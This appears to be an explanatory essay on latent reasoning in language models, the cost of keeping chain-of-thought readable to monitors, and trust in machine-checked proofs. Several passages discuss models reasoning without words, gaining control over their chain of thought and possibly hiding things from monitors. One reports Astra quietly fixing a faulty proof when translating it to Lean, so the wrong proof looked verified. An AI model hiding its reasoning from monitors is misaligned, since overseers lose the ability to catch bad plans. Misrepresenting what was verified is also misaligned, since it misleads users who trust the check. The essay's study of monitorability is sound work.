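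As the model repeated its layers, its state settled down for some tokens but kept moving in a loop for others, including some that mattered in arithmetic problems. Even a pattern of activations that looks this alien can represent something as familiar as a number.

Extra rounds don't always help, so a model that can take a thousand unwritten steps may not use them well. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) calls these models' response to more rounds "unreliable" and tries to make the models more stable.

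### How much does a wider channel help?

Coconut and recurrent depth change several things at once, so it's hard to tell how much the narrowness of tokens limits reasoning. Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer allows a cleaner comparison. It still writes ordinary tokens, but feeds each one back to the first layer combined with the last layer's state. Writing 1,000 tokens still takes 1,000 passes through the layers, so the only change is that each pass receives more information from the one before.

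Such a model is slow to train. When an ordinary transformer trains on a page of text, it can process every token at the same time because the whole page is already available. With feedback, each input also depends on the state that the previous token produced, so the model would have to process the page one token at a time. This is a practical reason why developers have preferred text, whatever its drawbacks for reasoning.

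Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model process the same page two or three times. Each extra pass uses the states from the previous pass, shifted by one token, so the model can still process the whole page at once. They trained normally on the first 75% of the text and added extra passes only for the rest.

They then trained all the models to follow instructions and tested them on mathematics and programming. The models had one billion parameters, and the figures are percentages:

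| Test | Ordinary model | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback model, feedback on | Feedback on, question processed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.4 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 73.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 49.0 | 48.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.2 | 41.4 | 42.3 |

All of these models learned from 400 billion tokens in their main training, but the extra passes increased the computing power the feedback model needed to about 1.5 times as much. A fairer comparison might be with an ordinary model that learned from a trillion tokens and needed more computing power than the feedback model. The best version of the feedback model still scored higher on three of the four tests, though never by more than about three points.

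The most telling comparison is between the same model with feedback off and on, because the parameters are identical. Feedback raised its scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points. This gain is useful but small compared with how much more a full state can hold than a token. Small models working on fairly easy problems may not have much to pass on that a few words can't express. A larger model partway through a difficult proof might gain more, but no published experiment of this kind has tested that.

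Before the model learned to follow instructions, feedback also tended to shorten its written working, as we would expect if it was keeping some intermediate results in its state. The effect weakened after the model learned from ordinary worked examples, which Wang and colleagues suspect taught it to write everything out again. Other groups are trying similar designs. For example, *T^2MLR* (2026) passes the state from a middle layer back to an earlier middle layer.

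### People also think without words

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* that people don't always think in language. If they are right, latent reasoning is less clearly a departure from human thought. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all their ability to use language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, play chess and work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people also show that the areas that respond strongly to language respond little or not at all while people do sums or solve puzzles.

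These patients usually learned language long before their injury, and it may have helped them acquire abilities they could later use without it. The evidence is therefore stronger about what happens while people think than about how they learn to think.

Fedorenko and colleagues also point to features of languages that make communication efficient, such as the tendency of common words to be short. If they are right, a language model that reasons in English uses a tool that people developed mainly to share thoughts rather than to work things out. But a model can also write in mathematical notation and programming languages, which people didn't develop mainly to share thoughts.

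Much human thinking is wordless, so a machine's reasoning isn't beyond human understanding just because the machine didn't put it into words. For example, Anthropic's researchers found that one step in Claude's latent reasoning was the unstated concept "spider", which is familiar to people.

However, people turn to writing when a chain of reasoning gets long. Hardly anyone multiplies two 30-digit numbers in their head, because they would lose track of the intermediate results. Language models can likewise do short stretches of reasoning without words, but have to write to go much further. The maximum length of those stretches depends on the model's design and seems to have changed a lot in 2026.

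### What Astra can do in its head

In early September 2026 The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), adds that this use is reportedly limited. One attraction of the technique is that it can reduce the computing power a model needs to answer each prompt, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

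OpenAI disputes The Information's report, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company denies that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. It says the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that nobody intended this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also complained of "confused reporting". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

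Pachocki's statement implies a limit on how much recurrence Astra can have, but it doesn't show whether the model reuses layers at all. OpenAI has never published how many layers GPT-4 has. If GPT-4 had 120, Astra could have up to 240 steps, either as 240 different layers or as 60 layers run four times.

How much a model can work out without words depends more on the number of steps than on whether layers repeat. Raschka points out in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers or a larger model would. But repeating layers makes it much easier to add depth. Redwood Research estimates that even doubling a model's depth this way would equal years of the usual growth.

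Tests of what Astra can do without writing are more informative than the reports about its design. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which the UK's AI Security Institute published on 2 December 2026, includes measurements of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. Problems were rated by roughly how long a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best result for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

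The LessWrong study found a similar jump on its own set of problems. Astra solved 77% of them without written working, compared with 39% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. The researchers estimate that Astra would solve half of the problems that take a person about 24 minutes, with a plausible range of 17 to 41 minutes. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says that Astra seems to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

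A problem that takes a student 40 minutes doesn't require 40 minutes' worth of sequential steps. A student who adds up 32 numbers does 31 additions one after another, while a network can add many pairs at the same time and finish in five rounds. The student may also spend half an hour on approaches that fail, whereas a network might try several at once or draw on a similar problem from its training.

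This may explain how Astra could improve so much without being much deeper. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so extra depth probably explains only part of the improvement. Astra may fit more useful work into each step or do more of it in parallel. Its gain from counting to 500 fits this explanation, since the numbers gave it more room but no more depth.

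Models still need to write out their reasoning to get their most impressive results. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which came before Astra, attributes most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The length of tasks that models could do without written reasoning had been doubling about half as fast as the length of software tasks they could do with it. Astra has probably narrowed the gap, at least in mathematics. But the agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result wrote an average of 13 million tokens each, and nobody has reported a model that could do anything comparable without writing out its reasoning.

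## What does it cost to keep an AI's reasoning readable?

The more a model can work out without writing it down, the more capability its developers may have to give up to follow its reasoning. Hu and Clune hoped that readable thoughts would instead make AI agents more capable. They proposed that agents learn from people who think aloud while they act, such as gamers who explain their plans on YouTube. They called this Thought Cloning because the agent copies the thoughts as well as the actions.

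### Copying thoughts as well as actions

A Thought Cloning agent has two parts. One reads the mission, everything the agent has seen and its earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought. The other uses that thought to choose an action. At each step, training tries to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

−α × log P(demonstrator's thought) − log P(demonstrator's action)

Each P is the probability the agent gives to what the demonstrator thought or did, and α sets how much the thoughts count. Hu and Clune set α to 2, so a thought adds about 1.39 to the loss if the agent gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.21 if the probability is 0.9.

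The agents learned from a million demonstrations in BabyAI, the maze of rooms described earlier, where a solver program stood in for the human demonstrators. An agent there sees only a 7-by-7 patch in front of it, so it has to explore and remember. Hu and Clune then tested the agents on new mazes:

| Agent | Parameters | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates actions only | 20.6 million | 1 million | 91.2% |
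| Imitates actions only, with a larger network and more data | 83.9 million | 2 million | 92.7% |
| Nearly the same design as Thought Cloning, but passes numbers instead of words | 82.5 million | 1 million | 65.5% |
| Thought Cloning | 82.5 million | 1 million | 96.2% |

The gap of about 31 points between the last two rows probably exaggerates how much the words helped. The agent that passed numbers did far worse than a simpler agent with a quarter of its parameters, and its results varied widely between runs, which suggests it was hard to train. The larger agent in the second row is a fairer comparison, and Thought Cloning failed about half as often as that agent (3.8% versus 7.3%).

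Readable thoughts also helped Hu and Clune fix a fault. One early agent wrongly decided to pick up a blue box and stuck to that plan for more than 2,800 steps. Reading its thoughts, they realised it had always received the solver's correct thoughts during training, so it had never practised recovering from a wrong one. They began replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own as training went on, and later agents gave up bad plans and tried others. Hu and Clune say the problem would have been much harder to find from the actions alone.

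So words can help an agent learn, but this doesn't tell us what happens once the agent is better than its teacher. The teacher here was a solver that could already complete every mission, and an agent working on an unsolved problem has no solver to copy. When Hu and Clune fed the solver's thoughts to a trained agent, the agent did almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, so its main weakness was that it didn't yet think enough like the solver.

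The loss also doesn't reward better ideas. If an agent thinks of a shortcut that the demonstrator missed, it must assign less probability to the demonstrator's thought, which raises the loss. Hu and Clune don't discuss whether this would keep agents at the human level, but they warn that agents could pick up human flaws, such as bias and convincing but false excuses.

A developer could start with Thought Cloning and then reward the agent for results, much as AlphaGo Master began with human games and went far beyond them. But rewarding only results does nothing to keep the agent's thoughts readable.

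### The price of clear wording

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a language model, to reason mainly by rewarding right answers. The model's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed several languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company added another reward when it trained the model's successor, R1. This reward was the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. For English, 180 English words out of 200 would earn a reward of 0.9. DeepSeek found that this made the model perform slightly worse, but kept the reward because people prefer text they can read. In a test on a smaller model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell a little.

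This is a small loss, but it brought only a small gain in readability. Someone who reads both English and Chinese could already follow text that switches between them, and a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still make no sense.

In the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported that training a model only to get school mathematics problems right made its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained it to also convince a smaller model that its solutions were right. The smaller model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, including wrong ones that another version of the large model wrote to fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking solutions from the version trained to be correct.

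The model trained this way became more accurate, but it improved less than a model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. Both models were solving school problems, so the difference can't have come from ideas people can't grasp. It probably arose because the first model was trained for two aims at once.

A later study, Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), makes unreadable text look more useful. Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most, though not Claude, sometimes wrote chains of thought that neither people nor other models could follow. They did this more on harder questions, but their final answers were clear. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53%.

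That large drop in performance came from removing text that the model had learned to use. A student would also do worse if we tore every third page out of their notes, even if the missing pages were in plain English. Jose also compared repeated attempts at the same question and found that the less readable attempts were no more likely to be right. The strange text may therefore be partly a by-product of training rather than a better way to think. To measure how much readability limits a model, we would need to compare this model with one that had learned to reason readably from the start.

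### The price of length

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains of thought on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). A chain of thought that reads "Use symmetry. The answer is 12" is legible but has poor coverage. DeepSeek's reward affects only legibility. Improving coverage has a different drawback, because the model has to write more.

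OpenAI studied this cost in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced tests of how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines the score as the share of bad cases the reader catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A reader that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.855, while one that flags everything scores zero. The reader in these tests was a model, GPT-5 Thinking, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person could follow the text equally well.

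According to the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power overall.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter to produce each token. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and one with 100 billion needs 8,000. The large model uses about 10<sup>15</sup> operations and the small one 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 60% more. A company might accept the extra computation for one important question, but not for millions of requests a day.

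A developer who uses a smaller model that writes out more reasoning spends more money and time, but unlike with the legibility tax, the answers are just as good. This works only if a smaller model can match the larger one by writing more. For the hardest problems that the largest model can solve, there may be no such model.

### Why models are writing less

According to The Stack, OpenAI said that chains of thought from Astra, a recent model, were often shorter than those of earlier models and left out evidence that a monitor needs, and that more of them were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI linked the change to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without first reasoning in words, and was confident that changes to the architecture hadn't caused it.

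OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined the possible causes more closely. According to Инк, it covers the changes in training from GPT-5 to Astra. It studied how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. Both abilities should make a model harder to monitor.

They found that models reason better without writing if the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better, or if its architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The finding about architecture is compatible with what OpenAI said about Astra, because a change can improve unwritten reasoning in general without having caused this particular shift. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect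 but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Models might one day use their control to hide things from monitors, although Инк reports that in some tests the models with more control were no better at this.

The finding about perplexity matters most here, because a language model's early training aims mainly to lower perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

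According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was also the first of these models that could make good use of a chain of thought. So better prediction first made written reasoning useful, and now seems to be making some of it unnecessary. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence for this trend and reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what the finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

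If that is right, the only sure way to keep a model dependent on writing is to stop improving its base model. That would be a far bigger sacrifice than a few points on a test or 60% more computing power, because nearly everything else the model can do also depends on the base model.

A model that can reason without writing may still write its reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the need to think out loud from the tendency to do so. An adult who can work out 17 × 6 mentally can still show the working if a teacher asks. But because the adult doesn't need the working to get the answer, a mistake in it may not affect the result. A tendency to write is therefore easier to preserve than a need to write, but it gives readers a weaker reason to trust what they read.

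Developers may be able to strengthen the tendency. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Suppose the output is either yes or no, and each seems equally likely without the chain of thought. We are then missing one bit of information. If reading the chain of thought lets us predict the output with 90% confidence, we are missing only about 0.47 bits, so the chain of thought has given us about 0.53 bits.

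Rewarding models for reasoning that is informative about their output improved monitoring in all three models tested. Their chains of thought had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had compressed the reasoning. The reward needs no human labels and no monitor, so it should take fairly few resources to apply. But a private code could also be informative about the output, so the reward doesn't by itself ensure that people can read the text.

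Korbak and colleagues warn that if training directly rewards a chain of thought for being short, polite or in a certain style, the text may reflect less accurately how the model reached its decision. The developer could then sacrifice some of the model's accuracy or use more computing power to keep the reasoning readable, yet get an account of it that is pleasant to read but wrong. However, they also expect that chains of thought may drift away from clear English if developers reward only results.

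### Can an AI beat someone who can read its plans?

Being readable might also put an AI at a disadvantage if its opponents are among the readers. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) offers a proof that, under certain conditions, an AI whose strategy is open to people cannot be superhuman. By his definition, a superhuman AI must earn more than a representative human in at least one game and never earn less in any other, and experts must never judge its play to be below average. The AI and the human play each game in both roles, as chess players take turns with the white pieces.

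He makes three assumptions about the contest:

- *Access:* at any point in a game, the human can read and copy the AI's program, and so knows its strategy.
- *Rationality:* the human always chooses the reply that gives them the highest expected payoff.
- *Freedom of the mind:* the AI cannot copy the human's brain in order to predict what the human will do.

The proof needs only one game in which the human does better, and Ismail uses the centipede game. In a ten-turn version, two players alternate, each choosing to stop or continue. Whoever stops on turn t gets t + 1 pounds, and the other player gets t − 1. Stopping on turn 1 pays the stopper £2 and the other player £0, while stopping on turn 10 pays them £11 and £9. If nobody stops, the player who moved last gets £10 and the other gets £12.

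Game theorists usually solve this game by reasoning backwards. On turn 10, a player gets £11 by stopping and only £10 by continuing, so they stop. The player on turn 9 expects this and prefers £10 now to £9 later. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so the first player stops at once and takes £2. In experiments on long games of this type, hardly anyone stops at once. People continue for a while and earn much more.

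An AI that stopped immediately would therefore be playing below average, so a superhuman AI has to continue at least some of the time. But a human who knows when the AI will stop can stop one turn earlier. If the AI plans to stop on turn 8, the human stops on turn 7 and gets £8, while the AI gets £6. The AI has earned less than the human in one game, so it isn't superhuman by Ismail's definition.

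Whether an AI counts as superhuman here depends largely on the experts' opinion. In the version above, an AI that always stopped at its first chance would never fall behind, because each side would collect £2 when it moved first and nothing when it moved second. It fails to be superhuman only because experts would think badly of its play.

The proof also seems to overlook an AI that acts partly at random, at least with these payoffs. Suppose the AI moves second, with a 60% chance of stopping on turn 6 and a 40% chance of planning to stop on turn 10. The human can get a guaranteed £6 by stopping on turn 5, but waiting until turn 9 gives them an average of 0.6 × £5 + 0.4 × £10 = £7. This is the most they can get, so a rational human waits. The AI then gets an average of 0.6 × £7 + 0.4 × £8 = £7.40. It can do the same when it moves first, using turns 5 and 9 instead of 6 and 10. A human who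 cared only about winning could stop earlier and finish £2 ahead, but Ismail assumes that the human maximises their own payoff.

Even if the proof can be repaired, its assumptions are far from real life. Nobody can work out the best reply to a strong chess or Go program, with or without its code. In the nearest real case, the attack on KataGo, a program needed a great deal of practice against a fixed copy to find the weakness. An AI may also be able to predict people quite well from their past behaviour, without copying anyone's brain. Ismail accepts that his result does not follow if the AI can predict the human, or if the human lacks access or is not rational.

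More importantly for readable reasoning, a person can know an AI's strategy without understanding it. Ismail's result is about predictable plans, and the human in his proof could predict what the program does next by running a copy of it, even if its reasoning made no sense to anyone.

Readable reasoning can put an AI at a disadvantage when an opponent sees it. An AI negotiating to buy a house, for example, will do badly if the seller can read in its notes that it can go up to £500,000. The buyer can avoid this by letting only trusted people read the notes. In science there is usually no opponent, and a proof remains valid no matter who reads the draft.

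### How much readability is worth paying for?

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, make the best-known case for preserving readable reasoning. They argue that transformers have to write during long chains of reasoning, and that they usually write in ordinary language because they learned from human text. This gives people a chance to notice a bad plan before a model acts on it. They recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

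Keeping an AI's reasoning readable could mean giving up some ability. A developer might return to an earlier version of a model whose reasoning became harder to follow during training, or decide against a new architecture. But Korbak and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably give up a little readability for a training method that made the model behave much better. They also worry that a firm commitment to today's chains of thought could rule out better ways to make AI safe.

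Silver and Sutton would let AI systems find their own ways of reasoning. In their essay on learning from experience, they call it highly unlikely that human language is the best possible medium for thought, and they expect machines to find more efficient ones. They acknowledge that this could make AI systems harder to interpret. Their argument is most attractive where we can check results without following the reasoning, as with a proof in Lean. It is weaker for an AI that advises a government, because the government may have little besides the AI's reasons to judge the advice by.

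A compromise would let a model reason in any form between its main steps, as long as it writes those steps in words. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that combine latent reasoning with some visible text. Mathematicians similarly condense months of sketches and false starts into a few published pages. In the road-map problem from the previous section, a model could search through sets of towns in its activations and write down only the route it found. Anyone could check the route road by road without seeing the search.

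This works well if the written steps are enough to check the answer. But suppose a medical AI writes that a patient has chest pain, that it has ruled out a heart attack, and that the patient should take an antacid. These main steps are easy to read, but the patient's doctor also needs to know how the AI ruled out a heart attack.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) mentions another option, which is to train a second model to translate the first one's reasoning into text that people can monitor. The first model could then reason in whatever form worked best, and most of the burden would shift to building the translator and checking whether its translations are accurate.

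Part of this dispute is factual. If unwritten reasoning lets a large model solve important problems that it could never solve in words, then Silver and Sutton are right that insisting on words would severely limit AI. If it mainly saves time, as the small gains from Wang and colleagues' feedback model might suggest, then insisting on words would mostly mean a larger electricity bill. A direct test, whose result both sides could accept, would give two large models the same computing power, require only one of them to reason readably, and compare them on unsolved problems.

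Developers who agree on the price of readability might still disagree about who should pay it. If one developer accepts 60% higher running costs, its customers can move to a rival that doesn't. If a model's unreadable reasoning led to a serious accident, many of the people harmed might never have used the model. So each developer has a reason to spend less on readability than would be best for everyone.

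Pachocki has warned against a race into what The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) calls "unmonitorability". The Free Press Journal reports that he proposes developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity, and promise not to pass them until they have a replacement for today's chain-of-thought monitors. To make such limits possible, OpenAI has published some of its own perplexity figures, although Pachocki acknowledges that they show competitors where the company stands. draganover wants every leading developer to go further and publish how perplexity relates to what its models can do without writing out their reasoning.

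In Europe, some of this may be required. The Next Web points out that the EU's code of practice turns the reporting Korbak and colleagues asked for into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Reporting is much less of a burden than running longer chains of thought or delaying a better base model.

A common limit would stop developers from undercutting one another, but it would also leave many more people worse off. Customers would pay most of the cost of longer chains of thought, and they could decide whether a readable answer was worth it. If developers held back their base models instead, everyone who might have benefited from a better model would have to wait, including patients who need a drug it could have helped to find.

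## Can people rely on reasoning they cannot follow?

People who can't read an AI's reasoning may still be able to tell whether its answers are right. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that you understand a piece of mathematics when you can "make it fit in your brain", well enough to work it out again from the main idea alone. Understanding a result in this way is much harder than finding out that it is true.

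We can check that 131 × 137 = 17,947 with a calculator or by following a long multiplication. We can also notice that the two numbers are 3 below and 3 above 134, so their product is 134² − 3², or 17,956 − 9. Someone who sees this understands why the answer is right and can use the same idea to work out 66 × 74 in their head.

Someone who trusts a calculator can check an answer without following any of the reasoning behind it. A student can follow every line of a proof and still not see why it works. Experts sometimes grasp the ideas of a proof before anyone has checked the details. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston says this happened with Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That proof had a serious gap, which took Wiles about another year to repair, so grasping the ideas doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

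### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie was colouring a map of the counties of England when he noticed that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties from matching. Mathematicians took 124 years to prove that four colours are enough for every map.

Appel and Haken finally proved in 1976 that no map needs more than four colours, with unprecedented use of computers. They showed that if any map needed five, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand small arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that a map containing any of these arrangements can't be the smallest one that needs five colours, so no such map exists. A patient person could follow any single step, but nobody could work through them all by hand.

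In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a traditional proof, because a traditional proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can check all of it. He thought the results of a well-designed experiment filled a gap in this proof. If he is right, our knowledge of the theorem rests partly on trusting an instrument, as our knowledge of physics does.

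But mathematicians already relied on reasoning they hadn't checked themselves. As a student, Thurston was surprised to learn that they cite theorems from papers they haven't fully read and accept some ideas that nobody has written down. Tymoczko seems right that trusting the computer rests partly on experience, but trusting a colleague does too, and the colleague may well make more mistakes.

Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt, because mathematicians wanted to understand the theorem. He compared them to a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises that a list isn't what they wanted. Later events support him. A team that included Robin Thomas found a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, but in 1998 Thomas still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a formal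 proof checker to verify a version of the proof, which removed most of the remaining doubt but didn't make the theorem easier to understand.

### What a proof checker can tell us

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much more extreme case, with 17 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

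Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why using one computer to check another's work isn't circular. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic, whereas a language model makes statistical guesses. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how several of these checkers accepted the proof.

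We therefore have better grounds for trusting the logic of this proof than that of most published papers. Human referees struggle with long proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the best way to pack spheres but couldn't certify all of it, so he turned to computer checking. AI makes the referees' job harder because they, unlike Lean, can be swayed by how convincing an argument looks. Terence Tao points out in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that terrible mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, whereas an AI's arguments look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

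However, Lean can't check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what we meant. Suppose an AI is asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its code accidentally defines a prime as any odd number. The proof is then trivial, because every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number, such as 100 = 1 + 99. Lean would accept it, and only someone who knows what a prime is would notice the mistake.

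The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was fairly safe from this problem because experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib. Many new theorems have less protection. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel (2026) examined a collection of machine-checked results from August 2026. People needed to read only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, compared with 20.6 megabytes of proofs, but the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an expert has to decide whether each one means what it should. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) likewise calls this a matter of human judgement rather than clerical work.

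We learn something from Lean's check of a proof only if humans can understand the theorem's statement. If the statement involved a concept no human could have, Lean's approval would show only that some string of symbols follows from the axioms. The steps of the proof don't have to be understandable. An AI could start from ordinary definitions, reason through ideas that nobody can grasp, and arrive at a statement about prime numbers. If Lean accepted the proof, we could rely on that statement without understanding how the AI got there.

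### When the explanation and the proof come apart

An AI company may publish a readable paper alongside its Lean code, but the two don't always contain the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When they asked Astra to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that Lean accepted the code might conclude that the original proof was correct.

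They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate claimed in the paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem uses five and reaches a weaker estimate in a different way. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Still, mathematicians who work through the paper may be following an argument that no machine has checked, without reading the one that Lean did check.

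Sometimes outsiders can't even check the reasoning. According to the same article, OpenAI says one of its models proved part of another Millennium Prize problem, on the foundations of particle physics. The company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

### How much is a checked proof worth?

Mathematicians disagree about how much they gain from a proof they can't understand. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) calls such a proof an intellectual dead end that conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". But that bit can be very useful when other results depend on it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Any theorem that depended on the hypothesis is now established, even though nobody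 fully understands the proof.

The computer's verdict that the proof is correct doesn't reveal any new methods, which may be the larger part of the proof's value. Tao has said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Someone will have to extract the proof's ideas to find out what it adds. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that the verdict makes it very likely that the proof will satisfy him too, but that he doesn't understand it yet and has to "do the work". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes Brian Conrad of Stanford as calling it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge released a proof he didn't fully understand.

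*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime. We don't know which kind this proof is. Alpöge admits that his code is "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, and he expects mathematicians to simplify the argument a great deal. If they do, the period in which people rely on the proof without understanding it will be short.

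Some theorems may have no proof that people can follow. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman imagines that the shortest proof of a major conjecture is 10 billion lines long. The declaration asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving its human-centred values may be worth a delay in results. Waiting wouldn't help with such a theorem, so they would have to accept the machine's result or do without the theorem.

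### Building a hard answer from easy ones

Most questions have no proof checker, so AI safety researchers have looked for other ways to rely on a system with more knowledge than its users. One hope is to build superhuman reasoning entirely from steps that people understand. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions. In factored cognition, a person splits a difficult task into parts that each take a manageable amount of time. Amplification, which Paul Christiano developed, uses AI to automate and extend this kind of human judgement.

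Amplification starts with a person who answers a question by breaking it into smaller ones, giving these to several copies of an AI, and combining their answers. Developers then train a new AI to give the same answers as this team directly, without splitting up the question. The person now works with copies of the new AI, which can handle harder subquestions, and the cycle repeats. If nothing goes wrong, the final AI should answer as an enormous organisation of careful people would.

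Suppose we want to know whether a 1,000-page diary contradicts itself about where its author was on any day, and each helper has only ten minutes. We could give each page to a different helper, who writes each date on a separate slip of paper, along with the places the page mentions for that date. We then sort the slips by date and give each date's slips to another helper, who checks whether they agree. If the diary covers 700 dates, this takes 1,700 short tasks, and nobody has to read the whole diary.

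One objection is that some insights can't be split into pieces. A careful reader might realise by page 600 that the author is slowly losing his memory, even though no single page shows it. A mathematician may need years of study before an idea occurs to them, and we can't divide those years among thousands of people who each know nothing about the subject.

Defenders can reply that a machine can supply the insight, and people only need to divide up the work of testing it. For example, an AI might suggest that the diary's author is losing his memory, and helpers could then count repeated stories and forgotten names in each part. Experts also found the main idea in the unit distance problem much easier to assess than to discover. This reply is good when the testers understand the suggestion, but if it depends on a concept they don't have, they won't know what to count.

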